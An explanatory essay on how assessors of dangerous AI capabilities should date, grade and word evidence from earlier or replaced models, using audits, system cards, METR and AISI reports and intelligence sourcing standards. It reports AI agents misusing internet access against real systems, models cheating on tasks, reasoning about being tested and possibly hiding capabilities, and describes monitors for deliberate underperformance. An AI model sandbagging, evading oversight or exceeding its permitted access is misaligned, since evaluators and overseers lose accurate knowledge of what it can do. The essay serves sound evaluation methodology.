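# Stating uncertainty in assessments of dangerous AI capabilities when the evidence comes from earlier models

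## What a capability assessment claims and why its date matters

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could help cause severe harm, such as coaching a novice through producing a pathogen or breaking into a company's network on its own. An assessment is a document that draws a conclusion about capability or risk from such tests and other evidence. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, describes evaluations as structured tests and uses "assessment" to mean the tests together with the analysis of their results.

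An impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno asks whether the skill weakens a real constraint on a particular person's or group's path to harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment does not supply the centrifuges needed to do it.

*FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, gives a short history of this young practice. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed a framework for evaluating extreme risks. A year later, Phuong and colleagues turned it into concrete tests, covering cyber skills and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. Developers now report results in system cards, which accompany a model's release and describe how the company tested it. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also test models, as do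 outside evaluators. The nonprofit METR runs AI agents on long autonomous tasks, and the company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has a separate report for each of 78 models. The tracker's chemical and biological benchmarks measure how often an attacker gets past a model's safeguards, so a low figure does not show what the model could do without them.

Most of these results reach decision makers through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that a developer names in advance as intolerably risky without sufficient safeguards. One common threshold is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making a biological or chemical weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes if-then commitments, under which the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and monitoring if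 tests show that a model has the ability. OpenAI uses two levels, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could open new ones. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups biological evaluations by which level they help to judge.

A verdict on a model's capabilities depends on reasoning as well as test scores. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, the company's level for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the level for help with novel ones. Anthropic bases part of its case against CB-2 on an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Sometimes developers cannot reach a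 firm verdict. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

### What evaluators actually test

A model's name can cover many versions, so a careful evaluator records exactly which snapshot, or fixed version, was tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's card for that model, quotes a description of a check for refusals and deliberate underperformance in the dangerous capability tests. Anthropic drew the 1,000 transcripts for this check from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots as well as the final one. A result "for Opus 4.6" can therefore come partly from versions that were still in training.

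Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. AISI gave its agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs the agents used that access against real systems, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It had been able to resume most of its testing by October 1, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Published tests often use less elicitation than a determined attacker might, partly because strong elicitation is expensive and occasionally hazardous.

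A success therefore shows that the ability exists, while a failure may show only that the evaluators did not find the right prompt or that the model held back. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests establish only a lower bound on ability, so protective measures must go beyond what the tests demonstrated, though nobody can be certain how far. The position had not changed much by July 2026, when Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, judged that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. They ask evaluators to document the system version, the test environment, the task, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success, along with the assumptions that connect the test to a real risk.

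### An invented example: Model A and Model B

The following case is invented. In March 2026 evaluators tested Model A on a dangerous task, and it succeeded in 0 of 30 runs. In September its developer replaced it with Model B. A government office has commissioned a report, due in December, on what current models can do. The report's author starts with the March result and no result for Model B.

Model B is a successor, a later model that replaces or surpasses the one tested. The six months between the test and the replacement may be longer than is typical. On September 22, Anthropic was comparing Opus 5.5 with its Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the launch page for models whose system card is dated November 17, already uses Fable 5.2 as the Anthropic model in its comparison. The page also includes OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra, which scored 9 percentage points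 below GPT-6.2 Astra on a test of scientific work and cost more than three times as much to run on it. Academic work has the same problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits how far the models in published studies trail the best one available at the time.

### Four claims that reports blur

The December author could write four quite different kinds of sentence about the dangerous task, here called X.

| Claim | In the invented example | What would establish it |
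|---|---|---|
| This snapshot did X on this date (or failed to) | Model A succeeded in 0 of 30 runs in March 2026 | Complete records of the test |
| This snapshot can do X | Model A is able to complete the task | One genuine success |
| Current models can do X | At least one model available in December is able to complete the task | A genuine success by a model still available |
| Current models cannot do X | No model available in December completes the task reliably enough to matter | Failure by the strongest current models, over many runs and under strong elicitation |

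Claims about what a snapshot did are the safest because they stay true, provided the results were counted correctly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) relays examples from AISI. In tests reported in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10.

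One success shows that a model can do a task, but repeated failure is weaker evidence that it cannot. Mythos Preview can clearly complete the industrial attack in that simulation, and does so in roughly one attempt in three. It is harder to conclude that Model A cannot, because if the runs are independent, a model that succeeds once in every fifty attempts will still fail thirty times in a row more often than not. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find the same imbalance across the field in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* Evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something, but rarely produce statistically rigorous evidence that it cannot do so at a rate that matters for policy.

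The specific capability being claimed also matters. Musheno describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. He also describes a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. These results support the claim that models can help novices write a protocol, but not the claim that models can help novices make a virus. The trial also doesn't prove that models released since then can't help novices make one.

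A claim about "current" models covers all the models available on a particular date, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can recall. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. An author who checks only the leading closed model may correctly judge the highest capability available and still misjudge who has access to it. Whether an old result supports a claim about newer models depends on the direction of the result and on what has changed since.

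Of the four sentences, the inability claim, that models cannot do something or cannot do it reliably enough to matter, is the most easily overturned. No model had completed AISI's industrial control simulation before Mythos Preview, so the claim "current models cannot complete it" was true until that one release. Estimates of the trend have gone out of date almost as quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and by May two new models had significantly outperformed that trend too. Even at 4.7 months, task length would have doubled almost twice between Model A's test and the December report.

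Published claims that AI systems lack a capability do not always give the date of the evidence behind them. In the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues wrote of loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, that "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". According to the introduction, all the report's evidence dates from before December 2025. The Singapore Consensus, also by Bengio and colleagues, repeated the judgement in July, again with the word "current", and cited the report for it. The claim may well have been true in July. The Singapore Consensus also cites newer experiments on component skills, but treats them as early evidence about those skills, not as evidence that systems can cause a full loss of control. Still, a reader who sees only the July sentence cannot tell that its source relies on evidence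 more than seven months old.

### Likelihood and two kinds of confidence

Three quantities tend to run together in a phrase like "we are fairly confident that models cannot do this".

Likelihood is the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen. If the December author writes that there is a 40% chance that Model B would succeed at least once in 30 runs, that is a likelihood. (The 40% is as invented as the models.)

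Confidence in sourcing is how much the evidence should be trusted, given who produced it, how, and when. Full records of Model A's thirty runs, from a team that names the snapshot and describes its prompts and tools, deserve more trust than a single score in a press release. Weak elicitation lowers this confidence. Mowshowitz reports that, on one test of Opus 4.6's ability to subvert its overseers, Anthropic under-elicited the model badly enough to undermine Anthropic's confidence in the result.

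Confidence in the conclusion is how well the evidence and reasoning together support the judgement, including any step from an earlier model to a current one. The March test may be impeccable, which would give the December author high confidence in the sourcing. But confidence in "current models cannot do X" would stay low, however good the test records are, because nobody has run the task on Model B.

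A conclusion can be likely even when confidence in it is low. An author can think there is an 80% chance that Model B would also fail, but have low confidence in that estimate because there is little evidence and one new test could change it substantially. Intelligence agencies have official scales for such wording, largely because readers confuse likelihood with confidence.

### What a wrong answer costs

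A false "cannot" may lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards its own framework requires. If the weights are open, the release cannot be undone. Agencies may also delay defences that take years to build, such as the screening of DNA orders. A false "can" leads developers to tighten filters and block legitimate users. Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to get round Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards, while working to reduce its classifiers' false alarms. Musheno warns against restricting cyber-capable models so heavily that defenders cannot use them before attackers do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls the general problem the evidence dilemma, since policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. Where the harm would be severe and irreversible, the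 false "cannot" is probably the worse error. That does not justify writing "can" whenever in doubt, because officials will discount the next warning after several false alarms.

A model that has since been replaced failed thirty times in March. The December author has to decide from that evidence what to state about the models available in December, how likely that statement is to be true, and how much confidence to place in it. This means working out how old the evidence is and how good its sources are, deciding whether the March result is evidence about Model B, and putting a number on the remaining uncertainty. The author then has to word the judgement so that it distinguishes the March result from claims about December, and plan how to revise it once somebody tests the newer model.

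## Dating the evidence and measuring how far it lags

To judge whether Model A's failures bear on Model B, the December author needs to know exactly which system the evaluators tested, when and under what conditions, and how far that system is from the ones in use in December. Published papers often omit some of this information. In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor searched the full text of 4,757 papers that evaluate language models and found a test date in only 18.4% of them.

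### What to record for each result

The record starts with the exact model snapshot tested. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, checked 40 recent publications and found that only seven gave a dated version identifier or something equally precise. Gringras and Salahshoor also found papers that named only "ChatGPT", and for their main results they had to assume that the model was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

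The access route is the way the tester reached the model, such as a consumer app, a programming interface (API) or special access from the developer. It matters especially for dangerous questions. Iacono cites Anthropic's statement that requests that triggered Claude Fable 5's safeguards could go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. An outsider who put dangerous questions to the ordinary product could therefore have measured Opus 4.8 and recorded the results as Fable 5's.

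Test dates are the days the runs took place, and a publication date is a poor substitute for them. When three preprints in Iacono's collection went online on 15 July 2026, the newest models in them were already an estimated 455 to 722 days old.

The record of elicitation should cover at least the tools, the reasoning setting and the computing budget. The reasoning setting controls how much work the model does before it answers. The computing budget is the limit on time, attempts or tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. Evaluators need these entries to repeat the test on a newer model under the same conditions. The record should also list which safeguards were active, since a model that refuses a task may get the same score as one that cannot do it.

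The last entry records whether the tested version is the one the developer released. The two can differ, as they did when partly trained snapshots of Opus 4.6 were tested.

### The dispute over the o1 system card

In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, along with a system card. Readers noticed that o1 did worse than the earlier o1-preview on several of the card's tests. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the argument that followed. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run its preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. He wrote that the released o1 was better than o1-preview in every meaningful way.

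Roon gave two reasons: progress was so fast that OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and the preparedness tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off what it could do. The second reason is weak, because a safety certificate is only useful if it covers the version people will use. Zvi objected that when OpenAI released o1, it published results for a substantially weaker model under o1's name and did not say so on the card.

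The evidence for this account is good but narrow, since it comes from an employee's informal posts. Zvi asked OpenAI on 11 December which parts of the card described the released model, and had received no substantive reply by the afternoon of 13 December, when his write-up ends. He was also unsure which version the outside testers had used, though he presumed that METR had the final one. A LessWrong post, *reminder ai safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, makes the same complaint, but it credits Zvi and quotes the same employee, so it is not independent confirmation.

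None of this shows that the released o1 was dangerous. The card rated the model Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Zvi thought o1 might deserve Medium in other areas but would have been surprised by a High. The low ratings are less reliable, however. If the released model was stronger than the tested checkpoint, a success by the checkpoint would still have counted as a warning, but its failures were poor evidence about the model that customers received. Readers could have seen this if the card had included a single line naming the tested checkpoint.

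### Three reporting schemes

Several groups have since proposed lists of what a report should disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for developers' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, written after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, and reviewers give a report one point, half a point or nothing on each. The information has to appear in the report itself, so a pointer to another paper earns no credit.

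In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for a more common kind of study, in which researchers test a named off-the-shelf model on an applied task. The checklist adds seven fields to existing reporting guidelines: the snapshot, the evaluation date, the reasoning mode, tool access, scaffolding (the software that lets a model act in steps), the prompting strategy and the sampling parameters. It is still a candidate specification, open to comment.

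Iacono proposes Model Facts, a short block of details about the tested system, to go with a written statement of how current the paper's conclusion is.

| What to record | STREAM | VERSIO-AI | Model Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact snapshot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access route | No criterion | Access tier | Provider, access route and region |
| Test dates | No criterion | Yes | Yes |
| Tools | Yes, with scaffolding | Yes, with scaffolding | Yes, with retrieval and context handling |
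| Reasoning setting | No separate criterion, though a full description of elicitation would include it | Mode and effort | Effort |
| Computing budget | Limits on time or tokens, for full credit | Not among the seven added fields | Cost and number of repetitions |
| Active safeguards | Yes, with any attempts to get round them | Not among the seven added fields | Not listed, but the accompanying statement covers refusals |
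| Whether the tested version is the released one | Yes, with an estimate of the difference for full credit | Not among the seven added fields | Not listed |

The gaps in each scheme reflect who it was written for. McCaslin and colleagues wrote for developers, who test unreleased versions, so they included the item that was missing in the o1 case. To get full credit, a developer that tested only an earlier version must estimate how much the released version differs in capability. There is no established method for this, and McCaslin and colleagues accept a brief qualitative description. Academic researchers mostly test publicly available models, so the item matters less to them.

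More oddly, STREAM has no criterion for test dates. The standard's example answer gives timestamps for two snapshots of an invented model, but these show when the developer finalized each version, not when anyone tested it. The omission matters little on launch day, because the tests can't be very old. It matters more a year later, when a reviewer cites the report as evidence about current systems. STREAM does give credit for predictions about near-term performance, which that reviewer could at least check.

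All three schemes cover only reporting. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can satisfy their standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed. An author who draws on both system cards and academic papers needs every row of the table, and should write "unknown" where a source doesn't give the information. Iacono does this in his own paper, which he produced in two days with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in ChatGPT. In his Model Facts, he discloses that ChatGPT did not show him the exact model version or how it routed his requests, and that he had not logged the cost.

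### How current the claim needs to be

A complete record establishes what happened in the test. Iacono treats the conclusion separately, as something that goes out of date at its own rate. He uses the term "claim currency" for the extent to which a conclusion still has adequate support after models, tools or access have changed.

His claim-sensitivity table sorts conclusions by how easily they lose that support. The version below replaces his examples with invented ones about a dangerous task X.

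| Kind of claim | Example | How sensitive it is to new releases | What Iacono asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | No current model can complete X | High after a major successor or a large change in the test setup | Model Facts, a dated sentence, a note on newer models, and a partial retest where justified |
| Behaviour of a deployed product | The public version refuses requests about X | High when the developer changes the product, its policy or the access route | The full configuration, and a statement of which changes would reopen the question |
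| Error patterns and mechanisms | Models fail at X because they lose track of long plans | Variable, since the pattern may persist while scores change | A retest of typical failures |
| Effects on people and institutions | Novices attempting X trust wrong instructions from a model | Often lower | A judgement on whether the effect depends on the model's ability |

Iacono offers the table as a reporting aid and has not validated it as a schedule for when evidence expires. It is still useful for a reviewer with limited time. Most of the judgements that trigger safeguards under developers' frameworks belong in the first row, so those are the claims to check first.

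Iacono's model-currency statement is a single paragraph that gives the test dates and the exact system, names the kind of claim, lists any successors or material changes since the data were frozen, reports any retest and its outcome, and ends with the next review date. In his own statement, Iacono froze his data on 17 July 2026 and listed two Google models that had appeared by 27 July. He explained that neither affected his findings because they come from publication records, not from any model's test scores. A statement like this takes a few minutes to write and would have prevented most of the confusion over o1.

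### Four distances between the tested system and the current one

**Calendar distance** is elapsed time. Iacono counts the days from the release of the newest model in a study to the study's appearance. For an assessment, the time from the test to the date of the judgement is more useful. Calendar distance is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure how much the technology changed over that time.

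**Generational distance** is the number and scale of successor releases since the test. Two models that are each 200 days old can have very different numbers of successors. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the lag in both time and generations. Randomised trials were on average 2.81 generations behind the frontier, and preprints 1.73. The two measures ranked study designs in roughly the same order, with a correlation of 0.72.

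**Capability distance** is the difference in measured ability. *Frontier Lag* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale and which gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The gap for a paper is:

*score of the best model publicly available on the test date − score of the model tested*

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, so if a team tested the first when the second was the best model available, its evidence would lag by 7.9 points. Across four pairs of models from the same family and tier, one major generation apart, the average difference was about 12 points. Capability distance can reflect differences that release dates don't. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, but their scores differ considerably.

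The formula needs one change to be useful in an assessment. Gringras and Salahshoor compare each model with the best one available at the time of the test, so a team that tested the leading model gets a gap of zero no matter how old its paper becomes. The December author should instead use the best model available in December. Even then, the index is crude, because it measures general ability and a dangerous task may depend on a narrow skill. For example, according to OpenAI's figures, collected by Iacono, scores rose by 5.8 points on one benchmark and 15.1 on another from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6.

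**Configuration distance**, which Iacono calls system distance, covers everything around the model: reasoning effort, search, tools, memory, scaffolding and routing. It has no accepted scale, so the practical method is to go through the record line by line and note what has changed. Small differences can add up. If each of nine settings reduced a model's performance by a tenth, and the losses multiplied, only 39% would be left.

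*Frontier Lag* tries to illustrate this with real scores from a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and applies nine downgrades, such as an older and cheaper model, less scaffolding and fewer tools, to reach 9.9%. The final number deserves little weight. Only three of the nine steps use direct measurements, and each of those also involves a change of model version. The other six are estimates from the nearest public comparisons. The calculation also multiplies the steps together as if they were independent, though a better tool can sometimes make up for a weaker setting elsewhere.

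### What three audits found

Three recent audits have measured how far published research lags, each with a different ruler.

Gringras and Salahshoor's study is the largest. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. From 112,303 candidates, they kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. A language model extracted the details, and they coded a sample by hand to check its work. For the 12,668 papers where they could calculate a gap, the median gap was 10.45 points, a little less than a major generation. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

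The median gap of 10.45 depends heavily on a guess about when the tests ran. Where a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests ran 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that came later. An earlier assumed date makes the gap smaller because the best model available then was weaker. The median falls to 3.83 if the assumed delay is 365 days, and rises to 14.84 if it is zero, which for the undated papers measures the gap on the day of publication.

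For 746 papers, the test date was stated and the model had a score, so no date had to be assumed. The median gap for these papers was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure of 10.45. Researchers may also have run the tests in the undated papers much earlier than 180 days before publication, in which case 10.45 overstates how far behind they were at the time. The 365-day result is consistent with this. But papers that state their test dates may differ from the rest. In medicine 28% of papers gave a date, against 5% in coding, and researchers who report carefully may also choose newer models. The data cannot separate these explanations. The median gap was above zero under every assumption tested, but the largest was about four times the smallest.

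Gringras and Salahshoor also found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested more outdated models than papers with positive ones. The gap was 0.29 points smaller for papers with negative conclusions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a negative finding comes from an unusually old model, and has to look up which model the researchers used.

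The search also missed papers. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate from a sample of two large topic areas that they found about 60% of the relevant work since 2023.

Iacono's audit is much smaller, and anyone can check it record by record. He chose 40 publications from the year to 17 July 2026, aiming for variety, and recorded the age of the newest model in each. The median age was 281 days, and the middle half ran from 75 to 478 days. Journal articles had a median of 395 days and preprints 56. In 35 of the 40, the researchers had tested at least one model family that already had a public successor. Only three clearly reran any of their tests on a newer model.

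Iacono picked the records himself, so these numbers cannot be used to estimate rates for the whole field. He also coded the records alone. His method makes some papers look more current than they are, because it counts the newest model in a study even if most of the experiments used an older one.

In their medical audit, Bin Tareaf and colleagues collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, for January 2023 to June 2026. For 5,775 of them, they could measure the time between the release of the newest model family named in the study and the study's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters at the start of the period to 6.08 at the end, or from about four months to eighteen.

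Some of that rise was inevitable, because a model family that gets no new releases grows one quarter older every quarter even if researchers' habits do not change. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the lag would have been 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of families. Researchers instead moved to newer models fast enough to offset about 56% of the drift (95% confidence interval: 50% to 65%).

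Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies in the collection, tended to use the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. The difference appears to come mostly from the choice of model rather than from trials taking longer. Sixty-two per cent of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, against 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs, though there were only 22 such trials. The lag figures cover only studies that named a model in their title or abstract, which excludes nearly two thirds of preprints.

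People who assess dangerous capabilities are likely to face the same trade-off. The laboratory trial that Musheno describes is much closer to a real threat than a multiple-choice benchmark, but it used models from mid-2025. An assessor who cites only the newest evidence may leave out the best-designed study.

The audits report different rates of model identification, mainly because they use different criteria. Bin Tareaf and colleagues accepted a version, an access date or a sampling setting, and 67.8% of the studies that named a model met that standard. Iacono required a dated snapshot or something as precise, which seven of his 40 records had. His standard is safer for deciding whether two teams tested the same system.

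All three audits cover academic literature, not developers' dangerous capability reports. Developers usually test their own newest models, so their results probably start much closer to the frontier and then age as successors appear. Neither 10.45 points nor 281 days is therefore a suitable standard discount for a system card, and the lag needs to be measured separately for each result.

A large distance is a reason to ask whether a finding still holds, but it does not show that the finding is wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They did not rerun any of the studies with newer models, which may fail in the same way. Iacono adds that a 500-day-old study can remain authoritative on the system it tested, while a 20-day-old benchmark may already mislead if its authors left out the test setup or wrote their conclusion about "AI" in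 general.

### The record for Model A

The December author writes to the evaluators, who send their logs. All the entries below are invented.

| Field | Model A |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | model-a-2026-02-18 |
| Access route | Developer's API, through an evaluator account |
| Safeguards | Content filter switched off; no run ended in a refusal |
| Test dates | 9 to 12 March 2026 |
| Tools | Code sandbox; no web search |
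| Reasoning setting | Medium; the evaluators did not try the high setting |
| Computing budget | 500,000 tokens per run, one attempt per run |
| Same version as released? | Yes; the developer released this snapshot on 24 March |
| Result | 0 successes in 30 runs |

This is a good record, and it shows that the evaluators did not try Model A's high reasoning setting. The result of 0 of 30 may therefore understate what Model A itself could do in March, regardless of how Model B differs.

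The author then measures how far the evidence lags as of 1 December. The last run was 264 days earlier. Model B is one generation after Model A and scores 6 points higher on a general capability index, about half of a typical generation by the *Frontier Lag* measure. The configuration has also changed, since Model B comes with web search and uses the high reasoning setting by default. The author still has to look up the strongest models from other developers.

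With that done, the author can write a model-currency statement for the file:

> Evaluators ran the task 30 times between 9 and 12 March 2026 on the snapshot model-a-2026-02-18, with a code sandbox, no web search and medium reasoning. The result applies to that snapshot under those conditions. The report's central claim is about current capability, so new releases could overturn it. Since March the developer has replaced Model A with Model B, added web search and raised the default reasoning setting. As of 1 December 2026, nobody has repeated any part of the test on Model B.

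## Grading the sources

The logs for Model A show only what the evaluators did in March. Before deciding what the test implies about current models, the December author should also settle in writing how far to trust the evaluators and what the developer kept from them. Otherwise, an author who already expects Model B to be dangerous will tend to find fault with a test that suggests otherwise. Intelligence agencies have long had rules for this step, and most of them apply well to AI evidence.

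### What American analysts must write about a source

Two Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs) govern how US analysts describe their sources. The first tradecraft standard in ICD 203, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. The factors they may need to cover include the source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, as well as the "age and continued currency of information". That wording separates age from currency, as Iacono does for AI studies.

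ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets the format. Analysts give each source a numbered endnote that identifies and dates it. They add a source descriptor, a sentence or two on quality, when a strength or weakness of the source matters to a particular judgement. They should also include a descriptor when the information is much older or newer than the publication citing it, as is true of many papers in the lag audits. The directive strongly encourages a source summary statement, in which analysts describe the strengths and weaknesses of the whole set, name the most important sources and explain which of them corroborate or contradict each other.

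Two smaller rules are also useful for AI work. Analysts should cite the most original suitable source, and for at least a year they must keep a copy of any online material that might change. Agencies remove sourcing information from products meant for public release, but most AI assessors have no informants to protect and can leave it in.

| Factor | What to ask of AI evidence |
|---|---|
| Access | Did the source run the model and read the transcripts, or only read somebody else's report? |
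| Accuracy and completeness | Does the report cover every run, including the ones the evaluators discarded? |
| Technical elements of collection | Which snapshot, tools and settings produced the result? |
| Validation | Has anyone else repeated the test or checked the grading? |
| Motivation and possible bias | Who benefits if readers believe the result? |
| Possible denial and deception | Could the model have recognised the test and held back, or cheated? |
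| Expertise | Did the graders know the field well enough to tell a working answer from a plausible one? |
| Age and continued currency | When did the tests run, and what have developers released since? |

### The Admiralty code

NATO members and the Five Eyes intelligence partners also use the Admiralty code, a shorthand that grew out of British naval intelligence around the Second World War. It gives each item a letter for the source and a number for the information.

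| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by independent sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

An F means that the source's reliability cannot be judged, and a 6 means that the accuracy of the information cannot be judged. Neither is the worst grade on its scale. A new evaluation team with no track record gets an F even if its work is excellent.

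Graders are supposed to choose the letter and the number separately. If a usually reliable laboratory reports a score that contradicts everything else known about a model, the item is a B5. If an anonymous account reports something that three independent teams have confirmed, it is an F1.

People find it hard to grade the source and the information separately. In *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (1968), Baker, McKendry and Mace studied how US Army personnel used the code and found that the two grades mostly rose and fell together, and that B2 was a common choice. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975), Michael Samet asked Army intelligence officers to express the grades as probabilities, and their answers varied widely. Both studies are half a century old and involved soldiers, not AI evaluators, but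 there is little reason to think that people have become better at this. Readers would therefore learn very little from a bare "B2" in an AI assessment. Its author should write the reason beside each grade and, where the judgement matters, ask a colleague to grade the same item without seeing the first answer.

The code also has no symbol for the age of information, so an item graded A1 in March is still graded A1 in December, even if it is no longer true.

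### Self-reports and tests with limited access

Developers know their own models best, but they also have the most to gain from a reassuring result. This incentive is a reason to ask for more outside support when a company reports that its model failed a dangerous task than when it reports a success. The rule is imperfect, because a company that sells cyber tools may also profit from an impressive success.

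A developer's honest report of its own tests can still rest on too few trials. OpenAI's original system card for ChatGPT agent accurately reported that the agent failed all 16 attempts at a simulated network attack. When OpenAI retested the agent for the GPT-5 system card, it succeeded once in 30 attempts, and OpenAI attributed the difference to the larger number of trials.

Outside evaluators have less at stake, but they usually work with whatever the developer gives them. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the write-up. METR's informal understanding was that the review covered only confidential material, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. It still told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the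 evaluation should not be mistaken for robust formal oversight.

The verdict on Sol also depended partly on OpenAI's evidence. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither figure and relied instead on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. From these it judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. An assessor who cited OpenAI's scores and METR's verdict as two independent confirmations would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

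### METR's assurance checklist

METR had faced a related problem a year earlier with GPT-5. Over three weeks it tested gpt-5-thinking, the model's reasoning version, and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. The interval covers statistical error, but not the possibility that training had taught the model to hide its capabilities or that OpenAI had private tools that would have made it much more capable. More runs with the same access would not have settled either point, so METR asked OpenAI about both in what it called an assurance checklist.

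OpenAI's system card gives three assumptions that METR considered important, with summarised examples of the company's answers.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted | The danger if it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or otherwise make the results misleading | Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | A low score might reflect concealment |
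| The model was unlikely to be far better than its predecessors at deliberate underperformance or at sabotaging research | Measured capabilities fitted the growth in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning harder to monitor than METR assumed | METR's monitoring might miss the deception |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's own researchers had seen | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | Better-equipped users might get far more from the model |

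The answers did not change the estimate of 2 hours 15 minutes. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), they made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading, but METR did not quantify the increase.

METR's own evidence included an automated monitor's review of 789 runs, which found no clear sign of deliberate underperformance. But staff who read transcripts saw that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested, and in one case it correctly identified the test environment. METR accepted that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation, but thought that doing so undetected would have required an unlikely leap in ability. OpenAI's answers were part of why METR thought no such leap had occurred.

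This helps, because only the developer knows how it trained the model. But the assurances still rest on OpenAI's word, and "no known evidence" covers only what the people answering knew. A good source descriptor would credit METR with the measurements and OpenAI with the assurances, so that readers do not mistake the assurances for an independent finding.

The public version of the evaluation also has gaps. In a comment on LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato wrote that it omits details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions. A list of omissions is much more useful to readers than an unexplained redaction. But the missing wording matters to someone grading the assurances, because a heavily qualified answer and an unqualified one can be summarized the same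 way.

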